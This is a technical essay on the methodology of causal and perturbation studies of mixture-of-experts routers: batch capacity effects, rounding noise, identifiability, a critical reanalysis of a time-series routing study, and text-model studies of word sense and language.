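An unusual input can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Lin and Liu write that activation patching assumes, among other things, that the patch does not activate parallel pathways that are normally dormant. As an example, they cite a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues, in which patching what appeared to be the right direction in a model's hidden state changed the behavior as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

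Values from other prompts are safer replacements than zeros because the model actually produces them. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one layer with its output on 15 other prompts. Averaged over the replacements, this removed the layer's direct contribution to the prediction, but the results varied too much for a single replacement to be reliable. Values from other prompts still create unnatural combinations. If a hidden state from a recipe replaces one in a contract, the later layers have to process it alongside the contract's other tokens.

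The measurement still shows how the model responds to that intervention, but it may not show how the model works on ordinary text. Asiaee argues that randomly swapping 10% of a network's internal variables tests a different claim from swapping 50%. A study that uses noise should therefore report several noise levels and check whether the altered hidden states have lengths and router scores within the range found on ordinary text.

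### Other tokens in the batch

Models usually process prompts in batches. Comparing an original prompt with an edited one assumes that the other prompts in the batch don't affect the result. This condition is part of what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires that treating one unit not affect the outcome of another.

The Switch Transformer, which Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer introduced in 2021, violates this assumption. It sends each token to one expert, but limits how many tokens an expert can accept:

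$$\text{capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{N} \times \text{capacity factor}$$

With 8 tokens, 4 experts and a capacity factor of 1, each expert accepts at most two tokens. Suppose the first four tokens belong to prompt P and the last four to prompt Q. The router initially sends tokens 2 and 6 to expert A, but after an edit to P it also sends token 3 there. Expert A is now full when token 6 arrives, so token 6 skips the experts at that layer and its hidden state passes on unchanged. The edit to P may therefore change the output for Q.

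If a researcher runs the original and edited prompts in one batch, their tokens can compete for space in the same experts, so one prompt can affect the other's result. Running each prompt alone prevents this, but it also changes the experts' capacity, which depends on the number of tokens, and tokens within a prompt can still compete. Setting the capacity factor to $N$, the number of experts, works better because every expert can then accept the whole batch.

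Many newer models do not limit how many tokens an expert can process. OLMoE uses "dropless" routing, in which an expert processes every token the router sends to it, and DeepSeek-V3's developers report that it drops no tokens during training or inference. In these models, other prompts in the batch can still affect which experts are selected, but only through rounding errors.

### Numerical noise

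Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0, while (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1. Software uses routines that add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware, data type and batch size (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*). If two experts are nearly tied for the last place in the selected set, a rounding error can change which one is selected.

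Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens between two programs. Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a program for running models, and they then passed the same text through Megatron, a program for training them. Although the weights and tokens were identical, about 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different selection in at least one layer. If each of the 48 layers had differed independently 10% of the time, over 99% of tokens would have been affected, so the disagreements cluster somewhat in particular tokens.

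These switches affect the output. Ma and colleagues estimated the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the two programs' predictions. It was 0.0015 for this model and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which has no routers. When they recorded the expert sets in SGLang and imposed them in Megatron, but still had Megatron compute the weights from its own scores, the divergence for this model fell to 0.00075. Different expert sets had therefore caused about half of this model's divergence, and most of the amount by which it exceeded Qwen3-8B's.

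Two runs in one program should agree more closely than this, and with the same hardware and batch they may agree exactly. That agreement can be misleading, because an edit that replaces a one-token word with a two-token word changes the size of the computation, and the software may then choose another routine. A fair baseline is therefore a repeat run of the unchanged prompt with a different batch size or some padding. If the edit changes 12% of the expert sets and the repeat run changes 10%, the difference is little evidence that the router responded to the meaning of the edit. Reporting the router margins also helps, because rounding seldom switches experts whose scores are far apart.

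A repeat run shows how often experts switch without an edit, but not whether the router has learned to respond to the edited feature. A router with random weights would also switch experts when a word changes the hidden state. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating an analysis on randomised versions of a network, because several methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. For example, to test a claim that a router has learned to distinguish languages, a researcher could randomise that router's weights and repeat the test. With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

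### Identifying an effect and identifying the parameters

Statisticians also use "identify" for parameters. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited observations of a model's behavior would determine the parameter's value. Jiang and Tanner (1999), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures-of-Experts*, studied an older kind of mixture in which every expert contributes to the output and each is a simple regression model. Renumbering the experts or adding the same vector to every expert's router weights leaves all the mixture's predictions the same. Jiang and Tanner proved that, under certain conditions, these are the only ambiguities.

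Both ambiguities also arise in top-k routers that use the softmax function. Adding a vector $c$ to every row of $W_r$ raises all the scores by $c \cdot x$, which changes neither the expert set nor the weights. The length of one expert's router vector is therefore not meaningful by itself. The distance between two experts' vectors stays the same, and it determines the smallest change that can switch them. Deep networks have further ambiguities. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), changing the coordinates in a hidden layer and adjusting the function around it to match gives a different causal model with the same behavior.

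A switching effect does not depend on how the experts are numbered or which coordinates describe the hidden state, because it is a difference between outputs. If a researcher renumbers experts 3 and 7, the model still performs the same computation and the logit difference is unchanged. Claims about a single coordinate of the hidden state may not hold after a change of coordinates, which can spread that coordinate's value over many others.

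Training creates a different ambiguity, because models that route tokens differently can end up with similar perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small models with five routing layouts, which differed, for example, in whether a token passed through a layer's experts once or in several rounds. All 15 runs, three for each layout, ended with perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72. A standard linear router reached 32.76, and giving one of the five layouts an equally large router closed about two thirds of the gap. Even a router frozen at random values reached 35.03.

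These comparisons are between separately trained models, and in each one the experts had adapted to the router, so they don't show that the selection of experts hardly matters. Changing the selections in a finished model is a different intervention. In one of the trained models, a token passed through each layer's experts three times, and the router selected nearly the same experts each time. Making the model reuse the first selection still raised the perplexity from 34.62 to 37.26. In their other paper, Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked one expert that they associated with place names, and the probability of geographic words on relevant prompts fell by 23%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because the router selects only a few of each layer's 1,024 experts, so a random one was probably not running.

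Retraining also changes what each expert does. When Ternovtsii and Bilak compared models trained from different random starting points, the experts' weights matched no better than chance. The best-matching experts did promote overlapping vocabularies, with an overlap score of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0003 by chance. A claim such as "Expert 12 handles place names" therefore applies only to one trained model. To replicate it in another model, a researcher has to look for an expert with the same function. The models had at most 84 million parameters, so the figures may differ in larger ones.

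Redundancy can hide a cause even when a test correctly measures the effect of removing it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that counterfactual tests miss causes when several are each sufficient for the outcome. If expert 3 and expert 9 can each produce the right prediction without the other, removing either one alone has no effect. It would be wrong to conclude from these correct measurements that neither expert contributes.

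### From the tested prompts to a general claim

A result may fail to hold for other prompts because the sample was too small. For a score between 0 and 1, such as whether an edit switches an expert, Asiaee uses a standard bound. The sample average lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of independently drawn prompts is

$$n \geq \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

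The bound guarantees a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence with 738 prompts. The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. A simple version that allows constant checking has a margin of about 0.11 after 738 prompts. Asiaee also tests a tighter method that reaches the same certainty with 10 to 30 times fewer runs.

Testing more prompts of the same kind doesn't show whether a result holds for other kinds, which is the problem that concerns Joshi and colleagues. In their main example, changing an internal value makes a model refuse more often on the tested prompts. A researcher can then conclude that the intervention changes refusal under those conditions, but not that the value is the mechanism of refusal or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The paper also cites edits to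 a model's knowledge that fail when someone paraphrases the question, and interventions that stop working on unfamiliar text.

They want researchers to state what quantity they measured, which interventions they used, and which explanations the evidence cannot distinguish. Suppose that replacing expert 12 makes "shall" less likely in contracts. The expert might supply legal vocabulary, support verbs of obligation in general, or respond to numbered clauses. All three explanations fit the contracts but make different predictions for a rulebook written in everyday language, so the researcher should test such a rulebook next. Engmann and colleagues apply the same argument to inferring the effects of ablation from routing statistics.

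Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of interpretability claims could be read as going beyond their evidence, but this estimate is uncertain. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations under human oversight. When seven language models repeated the classification, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The argument doesn't depend on the exact share.

The main opposing view is pragmatic. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their final goal and judge methods by success on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would hold on the substitute task but fail on the real one. For routing, the two views recommend similar experiments. A researcher who wants to know whether an effect holds in Spanish can run the test in Spanish, with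 or without a theory of what the expert does. A theory is needed when the claim covers prompts that nobody can test in advance, as safety claims usually do.

Combining two valid results can also lead to a false conclusion because, as Mueller points out, counterfactual dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. For example, an edit may switch the experts, and the switch may raise the output by 0.3. If the edit also lowers the output by 0.3 with the experts held fixed, the two effects cancel and the edit doesn't change the output.

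### A checklist for reading a study

- What did the researcher change, and did length, word frequency or anything else change with it?
- Do edits of the same size that leave the feature alone switch fewer experts?
- Are the altered hidden states similar to those from ordinary text, and does the result hold under milder interventions?
- Do the experts have a capacity limit, and did the compared prompts share a batch?
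- How many experts switch when the unchanged prompt runs again, and how many switch with a randomised router?
- If the study divides an effect between the input and the experts, which of the two did it change first?
- Did the researcher choose the feature, the prompts or the stopping point after seeing the results?
- Does the conclusion extend to kinds of text, or to trained models, that the study did not test?

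## Perturbing the input of time-series forecasting models

A time-series forecasting model reads a sequence of measurements, such as hourly temperatures, and predicts the next ones. These models suit counterfactual tests because a researcher can change a number by any amount, whereas the smallest edit to a text replaces a whole token.

Abraha and Lucet (*RPATH*, 2026) ran the most direct test so far of which parts of the input affect routing in these models. They altered stretches of a series, ran the model again and recorded which experts the routers selected. They concluded that routing barely responds to superficial changes and that experts switch only when a change destroys the patterns the selection depends on. Their experiments show that some stretches affect routing more than others. The evidence for their conclusion about patterns is much weaker, mainly because the changes that switched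 experts were also larger than those that didn't.

### The model and the data

Most of the experiments use Time-MoE-50M, the smallest of three models that Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Time-MoE*. It has 12 layers with 8 routed experts each, and each layer's router selects 2 of them per token. Each time step is one token, so a 96-step input produces 96 × 12 × 2 = 2,304 selections. Attention brings in information only from earlier steps. Each layer also has a shared expert, which is twice as wide as a routed one in the code from the developers' initial commit on Hugging Face.

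Like OLMoE, the model in that code doesn't renormalise the weights of the experts it selects, but Abraha and Lucet record weights that are renormalised to sum to one. If the two selected experts have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, the model uses those as weights, but the recorded weights are 0.60 and 0.40. An edit that halved both probabilities would leave the recorded weights unchanged. This discrepancy doesn't affect which experts count as selected.

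Abraha and Lucet took 20 series from each of five standard datasets. Four contain oil temperatures from electricity transformers, measured hourly (ETTh1 and ETTh2) or every 15 minutes (ETTm1 and ETTm2), and the fifth is Weather. For each series, they chose a representative time step and the three experts with the highest weights at that step, across all layers, which gave 300 pairs of an expert and a sample. Some later experiments add data on electricity use and road traffic, for a total of 420 pairs.

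### Masked windows and graded scores

To find which parts of the input series affect an expert's selection, Abraha and Lucet set a window of 10 steps to zero, ran the model and recorded how much the expert's weight changed from its original value. They then moved the window 5 steps and repeated the measurement. They did the same with windows of 5, 20 and 40 steps and combined the results into a saliency map, which scores each time step by how much setting it to zero changes the weight.

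The effect of setting an input value to zero depends on the scale of the data. In the usage instructions on the *Time-MoE* GitHub page, each series is normalised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before it is passed to the model, so a zero is an average value. In an unnormalised series of values near 990, a zero would be far outside the range the model normally receives.

Next they applied 13 perturbations to the salient stretches and kept the one that changed the routing most, preferring smaller perturbations. They call smoothing, linear interpolation and replacement with the mean "gentle". They call zeroing, added noise and trend reversal (mirroring the values around their mean) "aggressive". The others filter out high frequencies or shrink the values toward the mean.

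A perturbation can change an expert's weight without removing the expert from the set, so Abraha and Lucet score partial changes too. If $w$ is the original weight, $\tilde{w}$ the new one and $r = |w - \tilde{w}|/w$ the relative change, their score is

$$V = \begin{cases} 2r & \text{if } r < 0.1 \\ 0.2 + \tfrac{4}{3}(r - 0.1) & \text{if } 0.1 \le r < 0.25 \\ 0.4 + 1.2(r - 0.25) & \text{if } 0.25 \le r < 0.5 \\ 0.7 + 0.6(r - 0.5) & \text{if } r \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

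An expert that drops out of the set has $r = 1$ and scores 1. If an expert's weight falls from 0.60 to 0.36, $r$ is 0.4 and the score is 0.58. A rise from 0.60 to 0.84 also scores 0.58, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the perturbation lowered the expert's weight.

The choice of thresholds matters. Abraha and Lucet combine $V$ with a measure of confidence in the saliency map to get a "focus score" for each pair, which averaged 0.563. When they tried three other sets of thresholds, the ranking of the pairs by focus score had a correlation of −0.121 with the original ranking. The count of changed expert sets doesn't depend on the thresholds, so it is the better outcome to compare.

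### The 300-fold gap

Abraha and Lucet call their main result the stability gap. They report that gentle perturbations changed the expert set in 1 of 300 cases (0.3%) and aggressive ones in 299 of 300 (99.7%). They also report that the expert set changed in 79.0% of the 300 pairs, which is 237 pairs.

These figures fit together if the kept perturbation was gentle for 1 pair and aggressive for 299, and if 237 of the kept perturbations changed the set. The search keeps one perturbation per pair, and 1 and 299 sum to 300. The figures can't all be success rates for the same 300 pairs, because if aggressive perturbations had changed the set for 299 pairs, the overall rate would be at least 99.7%. The 1 and the 299 also can't be a breakdown of the set changes found, since there were only 237.

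On that reading, the 0.3% is how often a gentle perturbation scored higher than all the aggressive ones. A gentle perturbation that switched experts would not be counted if an aggressive one scored higher. The results for a larger model, Time-MoE-200M, also fit this reading. Its rates, 0.5% and 99.5%, again sum to 100%, and 0.5% of 300 pairs would be 1.5 pairs, which is not a whole number.

Abraha and Lucet later repeated the search with only gentle perturbations, which comes closer to measuring a real success rate. The expert set changed for 13 of 300 pairs (4.3%), instead of 1. Routing is therefore fairly stable under gentle changes, but the overall rate of 79.0% is about 18 times as high, rather than 300 times.

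Even an 18-fold gap doesn't show that the routers respond to patterns rather than superficial detail. Larger changes to the input usually move the router scores further, so they are more likely to exceed the router margin. Suppose a stretch of a normalised series alternates between 1.0 and 1.2. Smoothing brings every value close to 1.1, a change of about 0.1, while zeroing changes the values by 1.0 or 1.2. Zeroing might switch more experts because its changes are about 11 times as large. A fair comparison would give the gentle and aggressive perturbations the same average size.

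The two categories also overlap. In a normalised series, zeroing a stretch replaces it with the mean of the whole series, and the "gentle" mean replacement also uses a mean. When Abraha and Lucet computed saliency maps with mean replacement or matched noise instead of zeros, the maps differed by less than 5% in 92% of cases. The maps show the relative importance of each stretch, so the absolute effects could still differ, but it is odd to put such similar operations on opposite sides of the main comparison.

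A router may also respond to the overall scale of a series. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026) reports that, in a different forecasting model, the choice of expert on 5,000 stretches of ETTh1 followed amplitude and volatility and depended on shape almost not at all. This is only an association in another model, but zeroing and noise both change volatility, so a response to volatility could instead explain their effect. Trend reversal could help separate the effects of shape and scale, because mirroring values around their mean changes the shape but preserves the mean and spread. Abraha and Lucet group trend reversal with zeroing and noise, so its own success rate is unknown.

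### Salient regions and other regions

The best evidence in the study comes from a control in which Abraha and Lucet perturbed either the most salient or the least salient region of each series and counted the changes in the expert set. The set changed for 210 of 420 pairs (50.0%) when they perturbed the most salient region and for 101 (24.0%) when they perturbed the least salient.

| Data | Most salient region | Least salient region |
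|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 41.7% | 13.3% |
| ETTh2 | 71.7% | 30.0% |
| ETTm1 | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| ETTm2 | 76.7% | 25.0% |
| Weather | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Electricity | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Traffic | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| All | 50.0% | 24.0% |

Both conditions use the same kinds of perturbation, so the size of the change is less of a problem here than when comparing gentle and aggressive perturbations. The difference appears in six of the seven datasets. Abraha and Lucet attribute the exception to the smoothness of the Weather data, where every time step may contribute about equally. Another possible explanation is the scale of the data. If the series was not normalised before it entered the model, zeroing any stretch of values near 990 would be a very large change to the input, regardless of where the stretch was.

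The control is almost guaranteed to show some difference, though. The most salient region is the one where masking changed the expert's weight the most, and the control then perturbs that same region of the same series, with zeroing as one of the options. Choosing the region with one kind of perturbation and testing it with another would be more demanding.

Causal attention could also produce part of the difference, because time steps after the one where a researcher reads the routing cannot affect that routing. If the representative step was in the middle of the series, the later steps would be the least salient whatever values they contained. Comparing only earlier steps would rule this out.

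Abraha and Lucet also compared their saliency maps with three simpler ways of choosing where to perturb: random maps, uniform maps that weight every step equally, and occlusion, which masks one step at a time.

| Method | Expert set changed, all perturbations | Mean graded score | Expert set changed, gentle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPATH | 50.5% | 0.377 | 4.3% |
| Random | 38.3% | 0.309 | 4.3% |
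| Uniform | 48.1% | 0.389 | 6.0% |
| Occlusion | 47.4% | 0.389 | 6.3% |

The first two result columns cover 420 pairs and the last covers 300. RPATH does clearly better than random maps when all perturbations are available. It beats uniform maps by only 10 pairs out of 420, which is probably within sampling error, and its graded score is slightly lower than theirs. Uniform maps spread the perturbation over the whole series, so they may succeed by changing more of it. With gentle perturbations alone, RPATH changes the expert set for 13 pairs, the same number as random maps and fewer than the other two methods.

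The control gives a more favorable result for gentle perturbations, which changed the expert set in 9 of 27 cases in salient regions and 3 of 31 in non-salient ones. With so few cases, most of this difference would disappear if a few had turned out differently. The 9 successes are also hard to reconcile with the single success behind the 300-fold gap.

All of these tests concern where a change occurs. They don't identify which feature at that location the router responds to, such as a peak, a sudden drop or a high average.

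### Why the saliency maps overlap

For each series, Abraha and Lucet compared the saliency maps of the three experts in pairs. They measured overlap as the number of time steps salient for both experts divided by the number salient for at least one. It averaged 0.677. Because the experts are usually in different layers and share no parameters, Abraha and Lucet interpret the overlap as a consensus in which several experts use the same features.

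The overlap may have a simpler explanation. All the routers take the same residual stream as input, so a change that alters the hidden state early on can affect the scores in every later layer. The scores could therefore depend on the same time steps without the experts checking anything. The overlap should also be compared with 0.339, the overlap found for random maps, rather than with zero.

Abraha and Lucet argue that the residual stream can't be the whole explanation, because layer 0 agrees closely with layer 9 (0.907) but much less with layer 8 (0.496). However, the first figure comes from Weather data and the second from transformer data, so the difference could be due to the data instead of the layers. They also infer that the overlap is a property of the architecture, because it is nearly equal in all five collections, between 0.671 and 0.682. This inference is undermined by the same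 later breakdown, which gives overlaps of 0.533 for ETTm1 and 0.885 for Weather.

To test whether learned routing produces the overlap, they replaced the routers' selections with random ones or gave every expert the same weight, and the overlap fell to 0.000. This result follows from the design, because masking the input can't consistently affect a selection that doesn't depend on it, so there is no meaningful saliency map to compare. Randomising the routers' weights would be a better control, since the selection would still depend on the input.

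If the overlap reflected useful checking, series with more overlap might have smaller forecast errors. The correlation between overlap and error was significant in only one of the seven collections, ETTh1 (−0.499, p = 0.025). With seven tests, one result of that strength is not surprising.

### A stability measure that misses most switches

As separate evidence for the stability gap, Abraha and Lucet added random noise to 100 series from each of the five collections, 20 times at each of three noise levels, and checked whether the selected experts stayed the same. Stability averaged 0.968 and ranged from 0.921 on ETTh1 to 1.000 on Weather.

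The measure pools the selections over time. For each layer, it lists every expert that the router selects at any of the 96 time steps, and it counts the routing as stable if the list is the same with and without noise:

$$A^{(l)}(x) = \bigcup_{t} S_t^{(l)}(x)$$

A layer makes 192 selections from only 8 experts, so the list will often include all 8. The router could then switch experts at nearly every time step without changing the list. If a router selected two experts at random at each step, the probability that a particular expert never appeared would be $0.75^{96}$, or about one in a trillion. Two unrelated sets of selections would almost certainly give the same list, so the random router would have a stability of 1.000.

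Real routers use some experts rarely, and the measure can detect when one of those appears or disappears. That may be what happened on ETTh1. But a score of 0.968 gives little information about how often experts switched at individual time steps. A more informative measure would be the share of the 96 × 12 expert sets that stayed the same, compared with the share in a repeat run without noise.

### Effects on the forecast

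Abraha and Lucet also tested whether the salient steps affect the forecast. They set the 20 most salient steps to zero in 140 series and measured the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the forecast and the true values. The error rose in 91 series, and the average increase was 26%.

The average percentage change depends heavily on a few series with small original errors. On ETTm2, for example, it was +45.9%, even though the error rose in only 7 of 20 series and the average error fell.

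A larger problem is that the Weather forecasts were probably not on the same scale as the data. The average error was 974,341, whereas Shi and colleagues reported 0.160 for the smallest Time-MoE model on normalised Weather data. Normalisation alone cannot explain the difference, because that would require a standard deviation of roughly 2,500, and the series that Abraha and Lucet plot varies only between about 988 and 992. The square root of 974,341 is 987, which is about the error one would expect if the forecasts were near zero and the true values near 990.

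The 91 increases include all 20 Weather series, whose errors rose by only 0.1% on average. Without them, the error rose in 71 of 120 series (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.055). If the forecasts for the other collections were also on the wrong scale, those counts are unreliable too.

Even if the errors were reliable, the test would measure only the total effect of zeroing 20 values. Zeroing removes information that attention, the shared expert and the original routed experts would all have used, so the forecast could get worse even if no expert switched. Measuring the part due to switches would require a run with fixed routing, which Abraha and Lucet didn't do. They also didn't zero the least salient steps for comparison, so the test doesn't show that the steps most important for routing are especially important for the forecast. Removing any 20 of the 96 values might have had a similar effect.

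The size of any effect from switching experts is hard to guess from the model's design. Shi and colleagues trained a version with ordinary feed-forward networks in place of the expert layers, and its average error was 0.272 instead of 0.262. The shared expert may also limit the damage from a switch. The switching test would still have to be run to measure the effect.

### Noise inside the network

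In another experiment, Abraha and Lucet added noise to the hidden states at layer 0, 4 or 8 and measured the change in routing weights at every later layer. The results show directly that a disturbance at one layer affects the routers after it.

The last layer's weights changed most, by 0.40 to 0.42 wherever the noise entered, which is 2.2 to 2.6 times the change at other layers. With the last layer included, the effect grew with distance from the point of injection in all three cases, so a disturbance doesn't simply fade as it passes through the network. Without the last layer, the correlation between distance and effect was 0.337 for noise at layer 0, 0.123 for layer 4 and −0.578 for layer 8.

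The experiment does not distinguish between two ways the noise could change the later scores. The noise could travel along the residual stream and change them directly, or it could switch experts in the next few layers, whose different outputs then change the later scores. Forcing the layers in between to use their original expert sets would separate these two effects. The experiment also measures weight changes, so the last layer's strong response does not necessarily mean that more experts switched there.

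### A model that routes by distance

Abraha and Lucet repeated the perturbation tests on Moirai-MoE, a forecasting model with a different kind of router. *Moirai-MoE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) grouped the hidden states of an earlier model into 32 clusters per layer and assigned an expert to each cluster. The router scores an expert by the distance between a token's hidden state and the centre of the expert's cluster. The small version has 6 layers and selects 2 of 32 experts per token.

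Gentle noise changed Moirai-MoE's routing on every input, compared with 0.3% for Time-MoE-50M. Abraha and Lucet note, however, that only about 20% of Moirai-MoE's individual selections changed. They conclude that learned routers develop a margin that filters out noise, while distance-based routers don't, and they recommend learned routers to anyone who needs stable routing.

The 20% figure makes the 100% figure almost inevitable. Moirai-MoE combines 16 time steps into one token, so a 96-step input gives 6 tokens and 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 selections. If each had an independent 20% chance of changing, the chance that none changed would be about one in ten million.

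Time-MoE makes 2,304 selections on the same input. If the 0.3% were the share of inputs on which any selection changed, each selection would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of changing. The 0.3% almost certainly measures something else, so it isn't comparable with the 100%. The perturbations don't match either, because noise counts as aggressive for Time-MoE but gentle for Moirai-MoE.

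Pooling the selected experts over time would distort the comparison further. Six tokens can use at most 12 of a layer's 32 experts, so a switch in Moirai-MoE will often bring in an expert that no token used before the perturbation. In Time-MoE, the new expert has usually already appeared at another time step. The models also differ in their numbers of experts and layers, as Abraha and Lucet acknowledge, so even a fair measure wouldn't show that the type of router caused the difference. Training two models that differ only in router type would test this.

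In Moirai-MoE, Liu and colleagues observed that the experts selected in the early layers follow the cycle in hourly traffic data, with different experts for rising traffic, peaks and falling traffic. The selection could depend on each token's values or its position, since both vary together in a regular cycle. Removing the first 16 hours of data would help test this, because it would move every later token one position earlier without changing its raw values. If each token still went to the same experts, the selection would depend mainly on the values.

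## Changing a word, a language or an instruction in text models

Researchers working with language models usually compare pairs of texts that differ in one chosen property, such as the sense of a word, the language or the presence of a document, because text has no equivalent of a slightly smoothed series.

Once a researcher has ruled out rounding noise, the edit as a whole must have caused any difference in the selected experts, because nothing else changed. The researcher needs more evidence to attribute that difference to the property they meant to change.

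### Measuring overlap

In the earlier four-expert layer, raising the third expert's score by 0.2 replaced the second expert with the third. The old and new pairs share one expert, and different measures of overlap give very different values for this change. Let $o$ be the number of shared experts, and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be expert $i$'s weights in the two runs, with zero for unselected experts.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
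|---|---|---|
| Shared fraction | $o/k$ | 0.50 |
| Jaccard index | $o/(2k-o)$ | 0.33 |
| Weighted Jaccard index | $\sum_i \min(u_i,v_i) / \sum_i \max(u_i,v_i)$ | 0.43 |
| Chance-corrected overlap | $(o/k - k/N)/(1 - k/N)$ | 0 |

The last score is zero because two random pairs drawn from four experts share one expert on average. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) use this correction in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* to compare models with different numbers of experts. The correction assumes that the router uses all experts equally often, which real routers don't do. If a top-1 router sends 70% of tokens to one expert and 10% to each of three others, two unrelated tokens share an expert 52% of the time instead of the assumed 25%, and their average corrected score is 0.36 rather than zero. Comparing two groups of pairs avoids this problem because the same baseline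 is subtracted from both.

When two texts differ in length, their tokens can't be matched one to one, so researchers average over tokens and compare how often each expert runs in each text. The averages don't show some switches, such as when two tokens exchange experts.

### Word meaning

Olson and colleagues tested whether routers respond to a word's meaning or only to the word itself. They used DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two sizes of Mixtral and two Llama 4 models. They asked each model to define a target word in context and began the model's answer with a phrase that ended in that word.

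Their first experiment compares the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs. Both sentences contain the same word, used in the same sense in some pairs and in different senses in others. Their example is "carry", which has the same sense in "you must carry your camping gear" and "he carries your camping gear", but a different one in "sound carries well over water". All six models selected more of the same experts for both sentences when the word had the same sense (p < 0.001).

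The effect is small, with chance-corrected overlap averaged over layers at most about 0.06 higher when the senses match. In DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 experts, a gap of 0.06 would be slightly less than half an expert per layer. In the Mixtral models, overlap stays at roughly 0.7 or more even when the senses differ, so the word and the fixed phrase before it seem to matter much more than the sense. The gap is widest in the middle layers. It tends to grow with model size, but Llama-4-Scout is an exception, and six models from three families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other differences.

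Rounding noise affects both kinds of pair, so it probably does not explain the gap. Similar contexts are a more plausible explanation. The two camping sentences share most of their words as well as a sense, and the router may be responding to the words for camping gear rather than to the shared sense. Comparing pairs matched for shared vocabulary would test this.

The second experiment replaces one word and keeps the rest of the sentence. In "My last show was glorious!", for example, it replaces "glorious" with either "splendid", which the dataset treats as equivalent, or "notable", which it doesn't. The equivalent word shared more experts with the original in all six models (p < 0.0001). The surrounding words are identical, so they can't explain this result. But equivalent words may also be closer to the original in frequency or style, and a poor substitute can make the sentence odd, as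 in "Will you efface me today".

The second experiment rules out shared context, the main weakness of the first, and the first rules out word frequency, the main weakness of the second. Together they are good evidence that routing follows something close to meaning.

A change in expert selection when the text changes doesn't show that the router learned to detect meaning, because the hidden states it receives may already reflect word sense. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that a router is a linear map, so similar hidden states must receive similar scores. In the middle layers of five models, pairs of tokens with similar hidden states had similar router scores, while pairs with different hidden states could have either similar or different scores. A control with randomised routers would therefore be especially useful here.

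### The same token in different contexts

A simpler test keeps one token and changes the text before it. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context. The sets of experts selected for the word overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. These results are consistent with early hidden states depending mainly on the token and later ones containing more of the context, but two examples don't show how large the effect usually is.

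Ternovtsii and Bilak report that, in one of their small models, the same token used 86% different experts in different contexts. Their example is "bank" in a river context and a finance context. The 86% is one minus the Jaccard index. An index of 14% means that the two sets share a quarter of their experts, so 75% of each set changed. This happened in two of the model's three rounds of routing, and in the third, half of each set changed.

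Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, ran a larger test with 64 sampled answers per problem. They recorded which experts ran while the model predicted a particular token, and compared the answers by weighted Jaccard index. In a Qwen model tested on ten problems, fewer than 5% of an answer's nearest neighbours at the token that ends an answer came from a different problem. In gpt-oss, fewer than 1% of the nearest neighbours at the marker that opens the final answer came from a different reasoning-effort setting.

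Routing at these points depends on more than the token the model is about to produce. But the router is processing the token before it, which may differ between problems, so an answer that ends in a digit and one that ends in a bracket could use different experts for that reason alone. The preceding reasoning differs too, so the test can't separate the effect of the problem or the effort setting from the effect of the text the model wrote in response.

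### Language

A translation changes almost every token but keeps most of the meaning. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared English sentences with their translations into 12 languages in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and gpt-oss-20b. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens. If $P$ is the average for English, $Q$ the average for the translation and $M$ their midpoint, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

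$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

The divergence is zero when the two averages are the same. Bandarkar and colleagues also adjusted it to account for routers concentrating their probability on fewer experts in later layers.

Routing for text in other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in the middle. In OLMoE, French and Chinese followed this pattern but most languages did not, probably because its developers trained it mainly on English. In Phi-3.5-MoE, the pattern appeared only with the first two layers excluded.

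The averages include the probabilities of experts that the router didn't select, so the divergence can rise even when the selected experts stay the same. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) counted the selected experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B on another set of parallel texts. It also found the greatest similarity between languages in the middle layers.

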